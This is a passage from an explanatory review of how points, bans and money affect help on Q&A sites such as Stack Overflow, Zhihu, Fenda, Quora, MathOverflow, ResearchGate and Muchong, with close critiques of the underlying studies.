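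Liu instead searched 3.8 million answers on 170 Stack Exchange sites, excluding Stack Overflow, for 56 words that language models overuse. From the spring of 2023, these words were about 14% more common than expected from their earlier trend, although many of the sites had announced rules against AI answers. The increase was about 29% on the one-third of sites where people had edited the fewest answers before ChatGPT's release, and zero on the one-third where they had edited the most. Liu had no record of which sites had a rule, so the results can't show whether the rules worked. Some people may also have picked up the words without using AI.

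*Unraveling the Impact* compared Stack Overflow with a programming forum on Reddit and found that after Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT answers, its answers were longer and received more upvotes, but users posted fewer questions and answers. The ban came within days of ChatGPT's release, so the comparison isolates the ban's effect only if ChatGPT would have affected both sites equally without it. The extra upvotes may mean that people took more care, or that those who would have posted weaker answers had left.

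### What enforcement costs honest users

Stack Overflow runs a daily program that looks for one user voting on many of another's posts in a short time, and cancels those votes. This stops the simplest kind of voting ring and protects victims of revenge voting. According to the company's help page, it also catches readers who find one excellent answer and then upvote the author's other posts, so the author loses points without having done anything wrong. A ring can avoid the program by spreading its votes over several weeks, which an enthusiastic reader wouldn't think to do.

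The daily limit of 200 points from votes slows a ring but doesn't stop it. A member could still reach 2,000 points, enough to edit without review, in ten days, or sooner with acceptances, which don't count towards the limit. Honest authors also miss out on points when an answer is unusually popular. Wang, Chen and Hassan suggested a similar daily limit on the edits that count towards a badge, or not counting edits that somebody later undoes. They warned that either rule might discourage people from editing. One user who had edited 12,433 posts pointed out that the site didn't tell editors when somebody undid their work, so they couldn't learn from it.

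Reviewing edits before they take effect takes volunteers' time. Shanto and colleagues tested a program that predicts which edits reviewers will reject, using features such as the editor's past record. On a strict setting, it flagged 14.6% of edits for priority review, including 41.7% of those that reviewers had rejected. If 15.7% of the test edits were rejections, as in the full data, more than half of the flagged edits were ones reviewers had accepted. The remaining edits would wait in the regular queue. The researchers suggest that a site could automatically accept the least risky of these if nobody reviewed them in time, which would save volunteers' time but let some bad edits through.

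Sites also test reviewers with audits, which are posts whose correct verdict the site believes it already knows. Fraudulent votes can spoil these tests. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues quote a user who complained of seeing audits based on mediocre questions with many upvotes, several of which had gained those votes after somebody offered a bounty. If the site treats such a question as good, a careful reviewer who judges it poor fails the audit.

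Bans have the most serious consequences. When a moderator deleted one ring member's account in 2016, the company kept the accounts of friends who had made more useful contributions, but warned them and cancelled their votes. Deleting an account normally cancels the votes it gave to people outside the ring too, although staff can keep them if there are many. Colleagues or classmates who read each other's posts can look like a ring, and in one case a moderator deleted one of two closely connected accounts and suspended the other. The company seems reluctant to ban more people. Some of the probable frauds in the study had votes cancelled repeatedly, in one case 78 times, and many were still active. Banning people after a first cancellation would remove repeat offenders sooner, but it would also remove innocent authors who had received many votes from one enthusiastic reader.

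## What happens when helpers are paid money?

Reputation points have little value outside the site that awards them. Several sites have also offered money, which can attract experts who wouldn't answer strangers for points. Money may also change how much people are willing to do for free.

Researchers have made two opposite predictions about how paying for some answers affects the number of unpaid ones. One is crowding out, in which people may see free answers as unpaid work and write fewer of them. The other is a positive spillover, in which people write more free answers because these help them sell something else.

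Paid work could also reduce free help just by taking up time, since a doctor who spends an evening on paid consultations can't spend it answering strangers for free. Comparing free help before the payments start and after they stop can help distinguish this from crowding out. Free help should return to its old level if paid work only took up time, but stay lower if it weakened people's wish to help.

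### Paid talks on Zhihu

The best-studied test of paying helpers began in May 2016, when Zhihu launched Zhihu Live, which lets users charge admission to live talks. By May 2018, it had hosted about 6,000 talks and had 7 million paying customers, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Answers on Zhihu remained free, so researchers could see whether people who sold talks posted fewer answers.

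Wang, Li and Hui (2022), in *Monetary Incentives and Knowledge Spillover*, compared all 2,240 people who hosted a talk in those two years with 4,467 who didn't. Monthly answers fell by 32.8% among non-hosts and by 18.3% among hosts. Hosts therefore ended up writing about 22% more answers a month than if their answering had declined as fast as non-hosts' (81.7% of their starting rate rather than 67.2%).

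This calculation assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way if Zhihu had never offered paid talks. The assumption is doubtful for the raw figures because hosts were better known. Before the talks, a typical answer by one of the earliest hosts had over four times as many upvotes as a typical answer by a non-host. Wang and colleagues therefore compared hosts only with non-hosts who were similar in how many answers they wrote each month, how long the answers were, how many upvotes the answers received, and how long the user had been on the site. For the earliest hosts, this reduced the gap in upvotes to about 6%.

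The researchers also divided the hosts into four groups by the date of their first talk, and compared the six months before each group's starting date with the six months after it. Hosts wrote between 9.4% and 40.8% more answers than the matched non-hosts, with larger increases in the later groups. In their *Online Appendix*, the researchers instead used May 2016 as the starting date for everyone and followed them for two years. They found an increase of 10.7%, which is smaller partly because many hosts gave their first talk long after that date.

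### Free answers as advertising

Listeners pay before they hear a talk, so hosts need a reputation to attract them. Wang and colleagues think hosts wrote free answers to build one. Zhihu also told users about a talk if they had upvoted the host's earlier work, so an answer about mortgages, for example, could help a host reach people who might pay to hear more on the subject.

The timing fits this explanation. The increase was about 14% when the researchers counted from the month of each host's first talk, but about 23% when they counted from two months earlier, which suggests that hosts had begun to answer more before they had anything to sell. Hosts with a low reputation should also have had more reason to advertise. In the third group, answers rose by about 35% among these hosts and 13% among those with a high reputation. The fourth group showed a similar difference, but the first two did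 not.

Higher fees were also associated with larger increases in the first three groups. In the third group, hosts who charged more than the standard fee increased their answers by 38%, compared with 15% for the others. The *Online Appendix* cites this as evidence that money was a major cause. But hosts chose their own fees, so those who charged more may have been more ambitious. The fee also made almost no difference in the fourth group.

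The clearest evidence of advertising is in the hosts' articles, which, unlike answers, don't have to address somebody else's question. Hosts published more articles after Zhihu Live began, but 16% of their articles named the service in the title or linked to a talk. When the researchers excluded these, they found no clear increase in three of the groups and only weak evidence of one in the fourth. Counting every article as free knowledge would therefore have overestimated the benefit to readers.

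The extra answers have another possible explanation. Publishing a book, for example, might lead someone both to answer more questions and to give a talk. Matching people on their past behaviour can't account for a change that is about to happen. A shared cause like this would also explain why hosts became more active before their first talk.

### The quality of the extra answers

Wang and colleagues found no significant change in the length of hosts' answers or in the upvotes they received. They also paid 147 people on a Chinese crowdsourcing site to rate 39,328 answers from the third group and its matched non-hosts. The raters saw neither the author's name nor the number of upvotes. On a scale from 1 to 5, hosts' answers improved by 0.03 relative to non-hosts', with a margin of error of about 0.1, so a large change in quality is unlikely.

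The raters were not specialists, though, and they gave each answer a single score that combined accuracy with other qualities. The researchers had all 168 raters score the same 50 answers and rejected the 21 whose scores didn't agree well with the average. This removes careless raters but wouldn't catch a mistake that most raters share, a problem that also arises when companies pay people to judge AI systems. The ratings also correlated more strongly with an answer's length (0.62) than with its upvotes (0.38).

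### After the talks stopped

Many hosts soon stopped holding talks, so we can see what happened once the income ended. The table shows how their free answers changed relative to those of matched non-hosts. Its percentages are converted from estimates in the *Online Appendix*, which excludes people who had abandoned Zhihu altogether.

| Hosts who soon stopped, by date of first talk | First six months | Second six months | Third six months | Fourth six months |
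|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | +3% | −5% | −12% | −19% |
| Second group | +9% | −5% | −16% | |
| Third group | +16% | −6% | | |

The declines of 5% and 6% could be due to chance, but those of 16% and 19% almost certainly aren't. With no more talks to advertise, these hosts fell below their old level of answering, rather than just returning to it as might be expected. This fits the theory of crowding out better than the idea that talks had merely taken up their time. Hosts who kept giving talks also kept writing extra answers for longer, though the effect shrank for them too.

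Wang and colleagues considered whether the former hosts were disappointed by what they had earned. If so, free answers should have fallen most among those who earned little for their reputation, but they fell slightly more among those who had earned a lot.

A harder problem is that the researchers identified these hosts by whether they had stopped giving talks. Someone who is losing interest in Zhihu will probably give up both talks and answers, even if money had no effect on their wish to help. Leaving out the few who abandoned the site doesn't solve this, because people can lose interest without leaving. The two groups also differed from the start, since hosts who carried on had typically earned about 58% more from their first talk than those who stopped. A more convincing test would be to close a site's paid scheme to a randomly chosen half of its hosts and compare the free answers of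 the two halves.

### Doctors and the level of pay

Kuang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Spillover Effects of Financial Incentives on Non-Incentivized User Engagement*, also studied the launch of Zhihu Live, using a different matching method. They found that paid talks led people to share more free knowledge and engage more with other users, but had no significant effect on how much knowledge they sought. This makes the positive short-term result more credible, but both studies examined the same change on the same site.

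The effect may depend on how much people earn. Qi, Wang and Yan (2021), in *The spillover effects of different monetary incentive levels*, studied health experts on Zhihu after the site introduced two paid products, Zhihu Live and Zhi Hu. In the short term, high pay increased the quantity and quality of the experts' free contributions, while low pay reduced both. In the long term, the benefits of high pay persisted, while low pay still reduced quantity but no longer had a significant effect on quality.

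*Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, a 2000 paper by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, reported a similar, older finding. A small payment may make helping feel like work without making the work worthwhile. However, the products differed in more than how much they paid experts. The one that paid better was presumably Zhihu Live, where a first talk typically drew more than 400 listeners. If Zhi Hu sold individual answers, it competed with free answers much more directly than talks did.

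Doctors on Haodf, a large Chinese medical site, can publish articles for free or charge readers for them. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Spillover Effects of Paid Functions on Physicians’ Unpaid Knowledge Activities*, compared 2,070 doctors who published paid articles between 2016 and 2021 with 5,383 similar doctors who published only free ones. Doctors wrote about 4.7 more free articles in a half-year when they also sold articles. The average in the data was 8.8, so this is an increase of roughly half. (The paper's abstract gives it as 473.1%, which seems to be the 4.731 articles in its tables misread as a percentage. In the same way, the abstract's 108% increase in length is an increase of 108 characters, or about 9%.)

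Even the smaller figure may be too high. The data for each half-year included only doctors who had published at least one free article in that period. They therefore left out any doctor who had switched entirely to paid articles, which is the kind of crowding out the study was meant to detect. Doctors may also write more articles of both kinds when they have more spare time.

The study also doesn't show whether readers got better medical information. Liu and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, because that would have required medical professionals to read the articles. They found that titles matched the text less closely after doctors started selling articles. Longer articles may explain some of this, since the measure compares a short title with the whole text letter by letter. But the researchers read some of the poorly matching articles and found that doctors often used eye-catching titles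 to attract readers.

### Does a higher price buy a better answer?

People in these studies earned money from another activity but answered questions for free. On Google Answers, by contrast, an asker could offer a fee for an answer and add a tip. This paid service ran from April 2002 until December 2006.

The main studies of the site reached different conclusions about the effect of a higher fee. *Predictors of Answer Quality in Online Q&A Sites* (Harper and others, 2008) reported that people who paid more got better answers. *Knowledge Market Design* (Chen, Ho and Kim, 2010), based on a field experiment on the site, found that neither the price nor the tip had a significant effect on quality. Jeon, Kim and Chen re-examined the question the same year and concluded that a higher price made an answer more likely, but no better. *Towards Monetary Incentives in Social Q&A Services* (Jan, Wang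 and colleagues, 2017) still described the research as divided.

The results can differ because of how researchers treat unanswered questions. Suppose an experimenter posts 100 questions at $10 and 100 similar ones at $30, and specialists grade the answers out of 10.

| | $10 questions | $30 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 60 | 90 |
| Average grade of the answers | 8 | 8 |
| Average if unanswered questions count as 0 | 4.8 | 7.2 |

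Tripling the price seems to raise quality by half if unanswered questions count as zero, but it makes no difference if the researcher looks only at the answers. An asker might care most about the last row, since they need an answer to their own question. The second row is more relevant to a site that wants to know whether money makes people more careful.

The second row could also hide a real improvement. The 30 extra questions answered at the higher price were probably harder than the rest, so an unchanged average might mean that people did better work on them than they would have for $10. To separate these effects, the experimenter would have to compare only questions that people would have answered at either price. Studies of Stack Overflow's point bounties have the same problem.

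Payment may also change what people ask. Jan and colleagues cite research showing that people ask fewer low-quality questions when they have to pay, because they think harder about what is worth asking. They also cite a 2008 study by Daphne Raban, which found that money was important in getting people to start answering, but that social rewards kept them taking part.

### Experts who set their own prices

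Askers on Google Answers decided how much to offer, while answerers on Fenda, a Chinese app that opened in May 2016, set their own prices. An asker on Fenda paid their chosen answerer's price, and the answerer recorded a reply of up to a minute. Anyone else could then pay one yuan, about 14 cents, to hear it. The asker and the answerer split this money equally, and Fenda took 10% of what each earned.

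Jan and colleagues collected 212,082 answers from the app's first eleven weeks. Fenda attracted experts, and the 4,370 whose credentials it had verified wrote 81% of these answers. That share is probably too high, because the researchers started their search from Fenda's list of experts. By Fenda's own totals for June 2016, these experts were about 0.04% of the app's 10 million users, and their answers in the data came to about a quarter of all answers. Half the experts earned $23 or less, while the son of a billionaire earned $33,130 from 31 answers about gossip and investment.

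A third of answers on Fenda arrived within an hour, and 85% within a day. The average wait was 10.4 hours, compared with 36.9 on Google Answers. But Fenda refunded the asker if no answer came within 48 hours, so slower answers earned nothing, and the researchers couldn't count the questions that nobody answered. Yahoo Answers, which paid nothing, averaged 8.25 hours, but anyone could reply there, while a question on Fenda had to wait for one particular person. Fenda later opened medical and legal questions to any expert who wanted to compete for a cash reward, and the average wait on those was 4.4 hours.

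Higher-priced answers didn't arrive faster, probably because the price reflected how famous the answerer was rather than how urgently the asker needed help. Jan and colleagues didn't test whether the answers were accurate. The number of listeners isn't evidence of accuracy, because people paid before they heard the answer.

### Bounty hunters

Fenda paid askers a share of the listening fees to encourage questions that would interest many people. About 40% of questions earned back their cost. Some users turned asking into a business. Jan and colleagues, who called these users "bounty hunters", found 111 people who had each asked more than 100 questions. They made up 0.13% of askers but asked 11% of the questions.

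The bounty hunters looked for experts who charged little but were still fairly popular. Each listener paid 14 cents, and the asker received half of that, less Fenda's 10%, or 6.3 cents. The table shows what an asker could expect to gain, based on the average prices and audiences that Jan and colleagues report.

| | Experts whom bounty hunters chose | Other experts |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a question | $0.80 | $2.49 |
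| Average number of listeners | 15.5 | 23.0 |
| Asker's income from listeners | $0.98 | $1.45 |
| Asker's gain or loss | +$0.18 | −$1.04 |

The more famous experts attracted more listeners but charged too much for the asker to profit. The busiest bounty hunter asked more than 1,300 questions in two months and made $194.20, or about 15 cents a question, close to the gain in the table.

This was within the rules, like point-chasing on Stack Overflow, and it may have produced some questions that people enjoyed, since bounty hunters had to think of something strangers would pay to hear about. But their questions also filled experts' queues, so other people's questions were less likely to get attention.

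A few users seem to have cheated. One answerer received 309 of 435 questions from a single account, which never asked anyone else a question. Those questions cost 16 cents each, less than the answerer charged other people. If the two accounts belonged to friends or to one person, each question cost them only Fenda's commission of less than two cents and made the answerer look popular to paying listeners. The answerer earned $689.90 in all and the asker $244. Jan and colleagues inferred collusion from this pattern, but they couldn't prove it, and a devoted fan might have behaved similarly.

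Whale, a similar American app, opened in September 2016. Its users recorded video, and most answered for free. It also gave away coins that people could spend on answers, and askers earned nothing when listeners paid with these coins. The researchers found no bounty hunters on Whale and thought this was because asking was rarely profitable there. That may be right, but their data included only 1,371 askers. Even if bounty hunters had been as common as on Fenda, there would have been only about two, so finding none is weak evidence that they were rarer on Whale.

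### Quora's payments for traffic

Quora also paid askers, but based the payments on how many people a question attracted. Ship 30 for 30's *Quora Monetization Strategy*, a guide for writers, dates the Quora Partner Program to 2018 and describes the payments as modest. Quora invited people to join by email. In *Quora*, a discussion on a writers' forum, a recipient named Caldecott quoted an invitation to earn money by "asking questions that many people want answers to". Quora closed the English-language programme in September 2022.

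These payments gave askers little reason to care whether the answers were any good. Suppose a site pays $1 for every 1,000 views. A detailed question about a rare tax problem might get 200 views and earn its asker 20 cents, even if the answer saves someone from a large fine. In the same time, the asker could post five versions of a question about a celebrity's height, get 2,000 views on each and earn $10. Readers would learn only one fact from all five, and they could easily have found it elsewhere.

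Former users have complained that this is roughly what happened. *Why Quora Isn’t Useful Anymore*, a blog post, quotes the journalist Nitish Pahwa, who interviewed a former Top Writer named Williams who had joined the programme. Williams said the programme was about finding questions that would draw more views and did nothing to encourage good answers. Pahwa said the site was left full of repetitive and nonsensical posts.

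The payment rule is documented, but Williams and Pahwa are giving an opinion when they say it caused the damage they describe. Quora changed in several other ways. It began to show advertisements in 2016. A former user told Pahwa that it had shortened questions to make them more visible on Google, which made it hard to ask anything complicated. Later it added answers written by AI. A researcher would need to compare questions from paid and unpaid askers, or the site before and after the programme, to find out how much of the decline came from the payments.

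Paying for traffic can also have better results. Liu and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Sun and Zhu of bloggers who began to receive a share of advertising revenue. The bloggers wrote more and better posts, but they moved towards more popular topics. They earned money from their own writing, so a better post could bring them more readers, whereas Quora's partners earned money from questions that other people would answer.

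### An answer, an audience or traffic

Quora has tried several payment schemes. Around 2017 it tested a "knowledge prize", a cash reward that users could attach to a question, but Jan and colleagues found that it produced fewer than ten paid answers a month. The Partner Program then paid for traffic. Yurieff reports in *Quora CEO D’Angelo On Paying its Writers* that in 2021 the company let popular writers charge readers for extra content and took 5% of the income. Quora also introduced Quora+, a $5 monthly subscription to certain answers.

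Each kind of payment leaves a way to earn more without giving better answers.

| What earns the money | Examples | A way to earn more without better answers |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | Google Answers, Quora's knowledge prize | Answer more questions and spend less time on each |
| An audience | Zhihu Live, listeners on Fenda | Become better known |
| Traffic | Quora Partner Program | Post more questions on popular subjects |

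Whether money increases free help may depend on what helpers sell. A host of paid talks on Zhihu has a reason to write free answers, because they can attract people to the talks. A person who sells individual answers has less reason to give similar ones away, because readers who can get them for free may not pay. This would fit Qi and colleagues' results for health experts, if the low-paid product did sell answers. It would also mean that a site could lose free help by choosing the wrong thing to sell, even if it paid well.

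Nobody has directly tested whether what experts sell, rather than how much they earn, affects how many free answers they give. A site could randomly offer experts the chance to sell either talks or answers, and adjust the fees so that both groups earned about the same. If only the experts who sold answers gave fewer free answers, the cause would be the kind of product and not the level of pay. The site would also have to follow both groups after the payments ended, since the fall in free answers on Zhihu took about a year to become clear.

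## Do points work among scholars?

On Stack Overflow, other users may know a programmer only by a username and a point total. Scholars who answer one another's questions usually already have a reputation from their publications and jobs, so points may add little to it. They can also often judge an answer for themselves, which should make their votes a better guide to accuracy.

Three sites have rewarded scholars in different ways. MathOverflow, a site for research-level mathematics, uses Stack Exchange's votes and points. ResearchGate, a social network for academics, combined members' papers and answers into a single score until 2022. Muchong (小木虫, also written Xiaomuchong), a Chinese forum for researchers, lets people offer virtual coins for papers, data or advice.

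### Papers and points on MathOverflow

MathOverflow opened in September 2009. A year later, Tausczik and Pennebaker surveyed 401 of its users, mostly frequent contributors, for *Participation in an Online Mathematics Community* (2012). About 82% used their real names, and 43% were professors, lecturers or postdoctoral researchers. One user hoped a potential employer would see his posts. Another thought a false name would be pointless because his research topics would identify him.

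In 2011 the same two psychologists had studied whose contributions to the site received high ratings. They measured mathematicians' standing outside the site by how many papers they had published, and their standing on it by their reputation points. Martin and Pease (2013) report in *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* that each measure was positively related to the ratings, independently of the other. For example, among people with the same number of points, those with more papers tended to get higher ratings. Paul and colleagues summarise the study in the same way, but neither summary gives the size of the effects.

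The result for points is unsurprising, since a point total is mostly the sum of earlier ratings. The result for papers is more interesting, because nobody can get a paper published by collecting votes. Accomplished mathematicians may write better answers, or voters may trust a name they recognise. An experiment like Hart and Sarma's that swapped mathematicians' names instead of point totals could distinguish between these explanations.

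### Do mathematicians answer for the points?

Users said that points didn't work. In the survey, they rated building a reputation lowest of seven reasons for taking part, with an average of 1.51, compared with 3.01 for getting information and 2.30 for helping others.

Their behaviour suggested otherwise. Tausczik and Pennebaker divided the site's first year into two-week periods and compared the feedback people received in one period with the number of answers they posted in the next. The score on their answers was the strongest and most consistent predictor of how many they went on to post. It also predicted whether newcomers would post a second answer. Newcomers whose first answer received a downvote had about half the odds of answering again, other feedback being equal.

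People may want recognition more than they admit, but the pattern could also appear if nobody cared about scores. A mathematician with a free month might write careful answers in the first two weeks and many more in the next two. Tausczik and Pennebaker acknowledge this possibility, and the feedback they measured explained only 4 to 8% of the variation in later answering. Jiang avoided this problem by giving programmers upvotes at random, but no one has run an equivalent experiment with mathematicians.

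If professional reputation replaces points, professors should respond less to scores than students do. Tausczik and Pennebaker found no significant difference, but the test was weak because only 217 people had both completed the survey and given their usernames. The estimated difference was 0.04, and the reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.23 in either direction. The overall effect of scores was 0.34, so professors could still be much more or less responsive than students. People beyond the PhD stage posted an average of 2.5 answers every two weeks, compared with 1.4 for everyone else, and were more likely to say that they wanted to help.

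Among people whose answers received comments, those who met more disagreement went on to post slightly more answers. Tausczik and Pennebaker suggest that scholars like to be taken seriously, even by critics. But their software measured disagreement by counting negations and negative words such as "difficult", which mathematicians often use without disagreeing with anyone, so it may have been detecting detailed technical discussion.

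Tausczik and Pennebaker also compare MathOverflow with Tricki, a wiki of mathematical knowledge that gave contributors no direct credit. About 100 people had edited Tricki by September 2010, while 5,268 had posted on MathOverflow by October. The lack of social rewards may partly explain the difference, though writing a wiki article also takes more work than answering a question.

Mathematicians have worked together successfully without points. In the Polymath projects, which Timothy Gowers started in 2009, they try to solve open problems in the comments on a blog. The first project had only 39 contributors, but Martin and Pease report that the series led to significant advances and to papers published under a collective name. Contributors received neither points nor individual authorship. They may still have gained some recognition, since anyone could read the discussion and see how the proof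 developed.

### The rise and fall of the RG Score

ResearchGate, which opened in 2008, gave each member an "RG Score" that it described as a measure of scientific reputation. The company based the score on a member's publications, questions, answers and followers, but never published the formula.

Orduna-Malea, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2017), in *Do ResearchGate Scores create ghost academic reputations?*, looked for the members with the highest scores in August 2016 and found 26 with more than 100 points. Answers were the largest source of points for 25 of them, and questions were the largest source for the other. Two had earned all their points from answers, including one with a score of 215. Among members who had earned most of their points from publications, the highest score was about 93.

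The top scorer had 440 points and had posted 2,889 answers, which accounted for about 405 points, or 92% of the total. This person's publications, with 2,914 citations, added only about 40 points.

Members could also get a score without answering any questions. Orduna-Malea and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis by Katy Jordan of 30 people who had one publication and had never asked or answered a question. Their scores could be predicted closely from the impact factor of the journal they had published in, which is roughly how often other papers cite its recent articles. An employer who saw only the score therefore couldn't tell whether a scholar had earned it by publishing in a well-known journal or by answering strangers' questions.

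Kraker and Lex (2015), in *A Critical Look at the ResearchGate Score*, objected to using journal impact factors to judge individuals. They also complained that outsiders could not reproduce the score or reconstruct changes to it. LSE's *The ResearchGate Score* (2015) reports that one of its authors saw his score fall from 4.76 in August 2012 to 0.02 by November, then rise to 1.03 in December. His behaviour on the site had hardly changed, so the company had probably changed the formula.

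Teixeira da Silva (2025), in *The Now-Defunct ResearchGate Score and the Extant Research Interest Score*, adds that some members posted joke questions, meaningless answers or copies of the same text, all of which may have counted toward the score. He also writes that the score could only increase. Members' own actions may never have lowered it, but the fall in 2012 shows that changes by the company could.

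In April 2022, ResearchGate announced that it would retire the score, and did so that August. The remaining Research Interest Score weights citations at 0.5, recommendations at 0.25, full-text reads at 0.15 and other reads at 0.05. Questions and answers have no weight of their own, though they can still raise a researcher's score slightly by attracting readers.

None of this shows whether the RG Score encouraged people to answer, since someone who enjoyed answering would have earned a high score anyway. The score's removal could serve as a natural experiment, because people whose scores came from answers lost a reward that people with only publications had never earned. Researchers would have only about three months of data between the removal and the release of ChatGPT, which gave scholars another place to ask questions.

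### Replies on ResearchGate

*Information Exchange on an Academic Social Networking Site* (Jeng, DesAutels and colleagues, 2015) covers 107 discussions from 2013 and 2014 on library science, art history and astrophysics. Questions received an average of 10.5 replies, and the first typically came after about 15 hours. The number of replies did not differ significantly by subject or type of question.

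*Which US and European Higher Education Institutions are visible in ResearchGate* (2018) cites another study of 2013 data that found most questions went unanswered. Jeng and colleagues' sampling may explain the contradiction, because they took discussions from a list of members' latest activity, where a question with 20 replies has more chances to appear than one with none.

Many replies may also be of little use to the asker. One person who asked for plagiarism-detection software received 55 replies, many of them addressed to other people in the discussion and about an ethical dilemma. A request for a list of social networks drew only eight replies, but one good reply could have been enough.

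A related 2015 study by Li and others examined which of 1,021 answers from these discussions members rated well. *Which US and European Higher Education Institutions are visible in ResearchGate* reports that members tended to favour fast, long and focused answers from authoritative researchers. Askers and voters on Stack Overflow also seem to favour early and long answers, so expert voters may share some of their habits. But a researcher who knows the subject may be able to answer quickly and at length, and the accuracy of the answers can't be judged from the ratings.

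Jeng and colleagues chose not to collect members' RG Scores, to protect their anonymity, so their results can't show whether people with more to gain from the score replied more often.

### Coins on Muchong

A coin reward on Muchong resembles a Stack Overflow bounty. The asker promises coins to whoever helps. *向管理员建议增设一个文献求助专区* ("A suggestion to the administrator to add a section for literature requests"), a 2009 post on another Chinese forum, for people who work with livestock, describes why this appealed to researchers. The poster, a company employee, needed journal articles but had no subscription. He had too few coins to ask on the academic forums, where he rarely posted, and nobody had answered his request on the livestock forum after three or four days. He suggested copying Muchong's coin rewards so that students could use their universities' subscriptions to help people like him.

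His account shows how a coin system can attract help but also shut out people who haven't yet earned coins. It is only one person's experience, though, and there seems to be no published study in Chinese or English of whether larger coin rewards on Muchong bring better replies.

Most research on Muchong has not measured the effect of its coins. *A Study on Measuring Knowledge Exchange Efficiency in Scholar Virtual Community* (Wan, 2015) found that knowledge exchange was more efficient overall on Muchong than on Pinggu, another academic forum, but that efficiency was falling on Muchong and rising on Pinggu. In *学术虚拟社区社会化交互质量的物元可拓评价与敏感性分析* (2022), experts rated the quality of interaction on Muchong as good overall but only average for the exchange of information. The sample was small, and a rating of the whole forum can't show what its coins contribute.

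Coins may also be useful for more than buying help. Wang and Mainwaring (2010), in *Incentives in the Wild*, studied an online community whose users exchanged virtual currency and developed their own uses for it. They concluded that these uses helped sustain the community and met needs that a fixed reward system would not. Their abstract describes it only as "a vibrant online community", so the finding may not apply to Muchong. In a small example of such an exchange on the livestock forum, another member gave the man who had suggested coin rewards one coin for his post.

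### Fetching a paper and giving a judgement

Coins should work best for fetching documents. A researcher who offers 10 coins for a particular article can check within a minute whether the file is the right one. A second copy adds nothing, so a larger reward can bring the article sooner but can't make it better.

Now suppose the researcher offers 10 coins to learn whether an odd result comes from a contaminated sample or is a real discovery. Two people reply and disagree. If the researcher could easily tell who was right, there would have been little need to ask, so the coins may go to whoever sounds more convincing. Raising the reward to 100 coins might bring a third opinion, but it wouldn't help the researcher choose among them. (Companies have a similar problem when they pay experts to write difficult tests for AI systems.)

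A survey gives some indirect evidence that rewards affect these two kinds of help differently. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *The influence mechanism of rewards on knowledge sharing behaviors in virtual communities*, questioned 429 users of four online communities. Higher rewards went with more sharing of explicit knowledge, which is easy to write down or pass on. Sharing of tacit knowledge, such as practical know-how, rose with rewards up to a point and then fell. The researchers suggest that too many rewards can weaken the motivation to share tacit knowledge. But the survey relied on users' own reports, and people who share more may also earn more rewards. Wang, Chen and Chen (2019), in *Can rewards promote user to share knowledge?*, reported almost identical findings, possibly from the same data, so they add little support.

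Only 14 of the 107 questions that Jeng and colleagues read specifically requested resources, and 11 of those were about art history. Among the replies, 31% supplied a resource such as a paper, link or image, while 53% gave opinions or feedback. Even a reply that supplies a paper may involve judgement, because the asker can confirm that the paper exists without knowing whether it supports the answerer's claim.

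Professional reputation can help where coins can't. An asker who can't judge an answer can at least check whether its author has published on the subject, and an author who uses a real name has a reason to be careful. On MathOverflow, other specialists can also check an argument step by step, even one that was hard to come up with. In a sample of discussions there, Martin and Pease found that 90% of questions received at least a partial or helpful answer. In 37% of the discussions, somebody acknowledged and corrected an error. Martin and Pease could count only the errors that people had discussed, and they say they have no idea how many others there were.

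## Who takes part under a points system, and who leaves?

Many of MathOverflow's contributors are professional mathematicians. Stack Overflow is open to anyone who programs, but 1% of the people who post there write about half of the answers.

That figure comes from Chhabra and Iyengar (2019), in *Investigating Ortega Hypothesis in Q&A Portals*. The title refers to the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who thought that progress in any field depends on large numbers of ordinary people. When Chhabra and Iyengar collected their data in August 2016, Stack Overflow had 6.5 million registered users, and 56% of them had never posted a question or an answer. The researchers ranked the other 2.8 million by number of posts.

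| | Least active 95% | Next 4% | Most active 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts per person | 1 to 37 | 37 to 151 | 151 or more |
| Share of all questions | 56.4% | 26.1% | 17.5% |
| Share of all answers | 24.1% | 25.1% | 50.5% |
| Share of votes on answers | 17.4% | 21.8% | 60.8% |
| Share of votes on questions | 34.8% | 31.9% | 33.3% |

The most active 1% of posters, about 28,000 people, received a large share of the votes on answers, mostly because they wrote so much. Their answers averaged 2.9 votes each, compared with 2.3 for answers by the least active half of posters, who had written only one or two posts each. Chhabra and Iyengar suggest that some of the least active posters were specialists who came to answer a single question they knew well.

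### What occasional contributors supply

Occasional contributors mainly supply questions, and the most active users rely on them for much of what they answer. The least active 95% of users asked 6.6 million questions, including 47.5% of those that the most active 1% answered. The busiest user on the site had written 33,135 answers and asked only 39 questions.

Chhabra and Iyengar's data don't support their further conclusion that the most active users are worse at asking questions. They used a network score that is higher for people whose questions attract good answerers. The scores of the least active 95% of users add up to 0.483, and those of the most active 1% add up to 0.227. But the first total is spread over 95 times as many people, so the average score is about 45 times as high among the most active users. These users also asked about 71 questions each, compared with 2.5 for the occasional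 contributors, and received about three times as many votes per question.

Frequent contributors seem to ask good questions, but there are too few of these contributors to keep the site supplied with questions. They are also unlikely to think of all the problems that less experienced programmers run into.

Some people who come to ask may stay to answer. Qiu, Mi and colleagues (2024) found in *Examining the Effect of Knowledge Seeking on Knowledge Contribution in Q&A Communities* that Zhihu users who asked more questions also wrote more answers. This is only a correlation, and people who spend more time on a site probably do more of both. All 4,643 users in the study had asked and answered at least once, so the sample left out everyone who had only asked.

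### Women, men and points

A site that gives more points for answers than for questions favours people who mostly answer. In a 2018 study, May and colleagues tested whether this put women at a disadvantage. Stack Overflow doesn't publish its users' gender, so the researchers inferred it from names and locations. They began with the 565,171 users who had at least 100 points. A program written for Stack Overflow names classified 238,150 as men and 24,717 as women, and couldn't classify the rest.

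When the researchers checked 100 profiles from each group by hand, they agreed with the program's label for 97 of the men but only 44 of the women. They ran a second, more cautious program and kept only the people both programs classified the same way. This left 10,571 women, whom they compared with 10,571 randomly chosen men. In a new check by hand, they agreed with the labels for 96% of the men and 84% of the women. The remaining errors probably make the differences between women and men look about a fifth smaller than they are, if the misclassified people are otherwise typical.

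| Average per person | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Answers posted | 19.5 | 39.8 |
| Questions posted | 16.4 | 13.5 |
| Upvotes given to others | 115 | 170 |
| Age of account in days | 1,718 | 1,925 |
| Reputation points | 942 | 1,703 |

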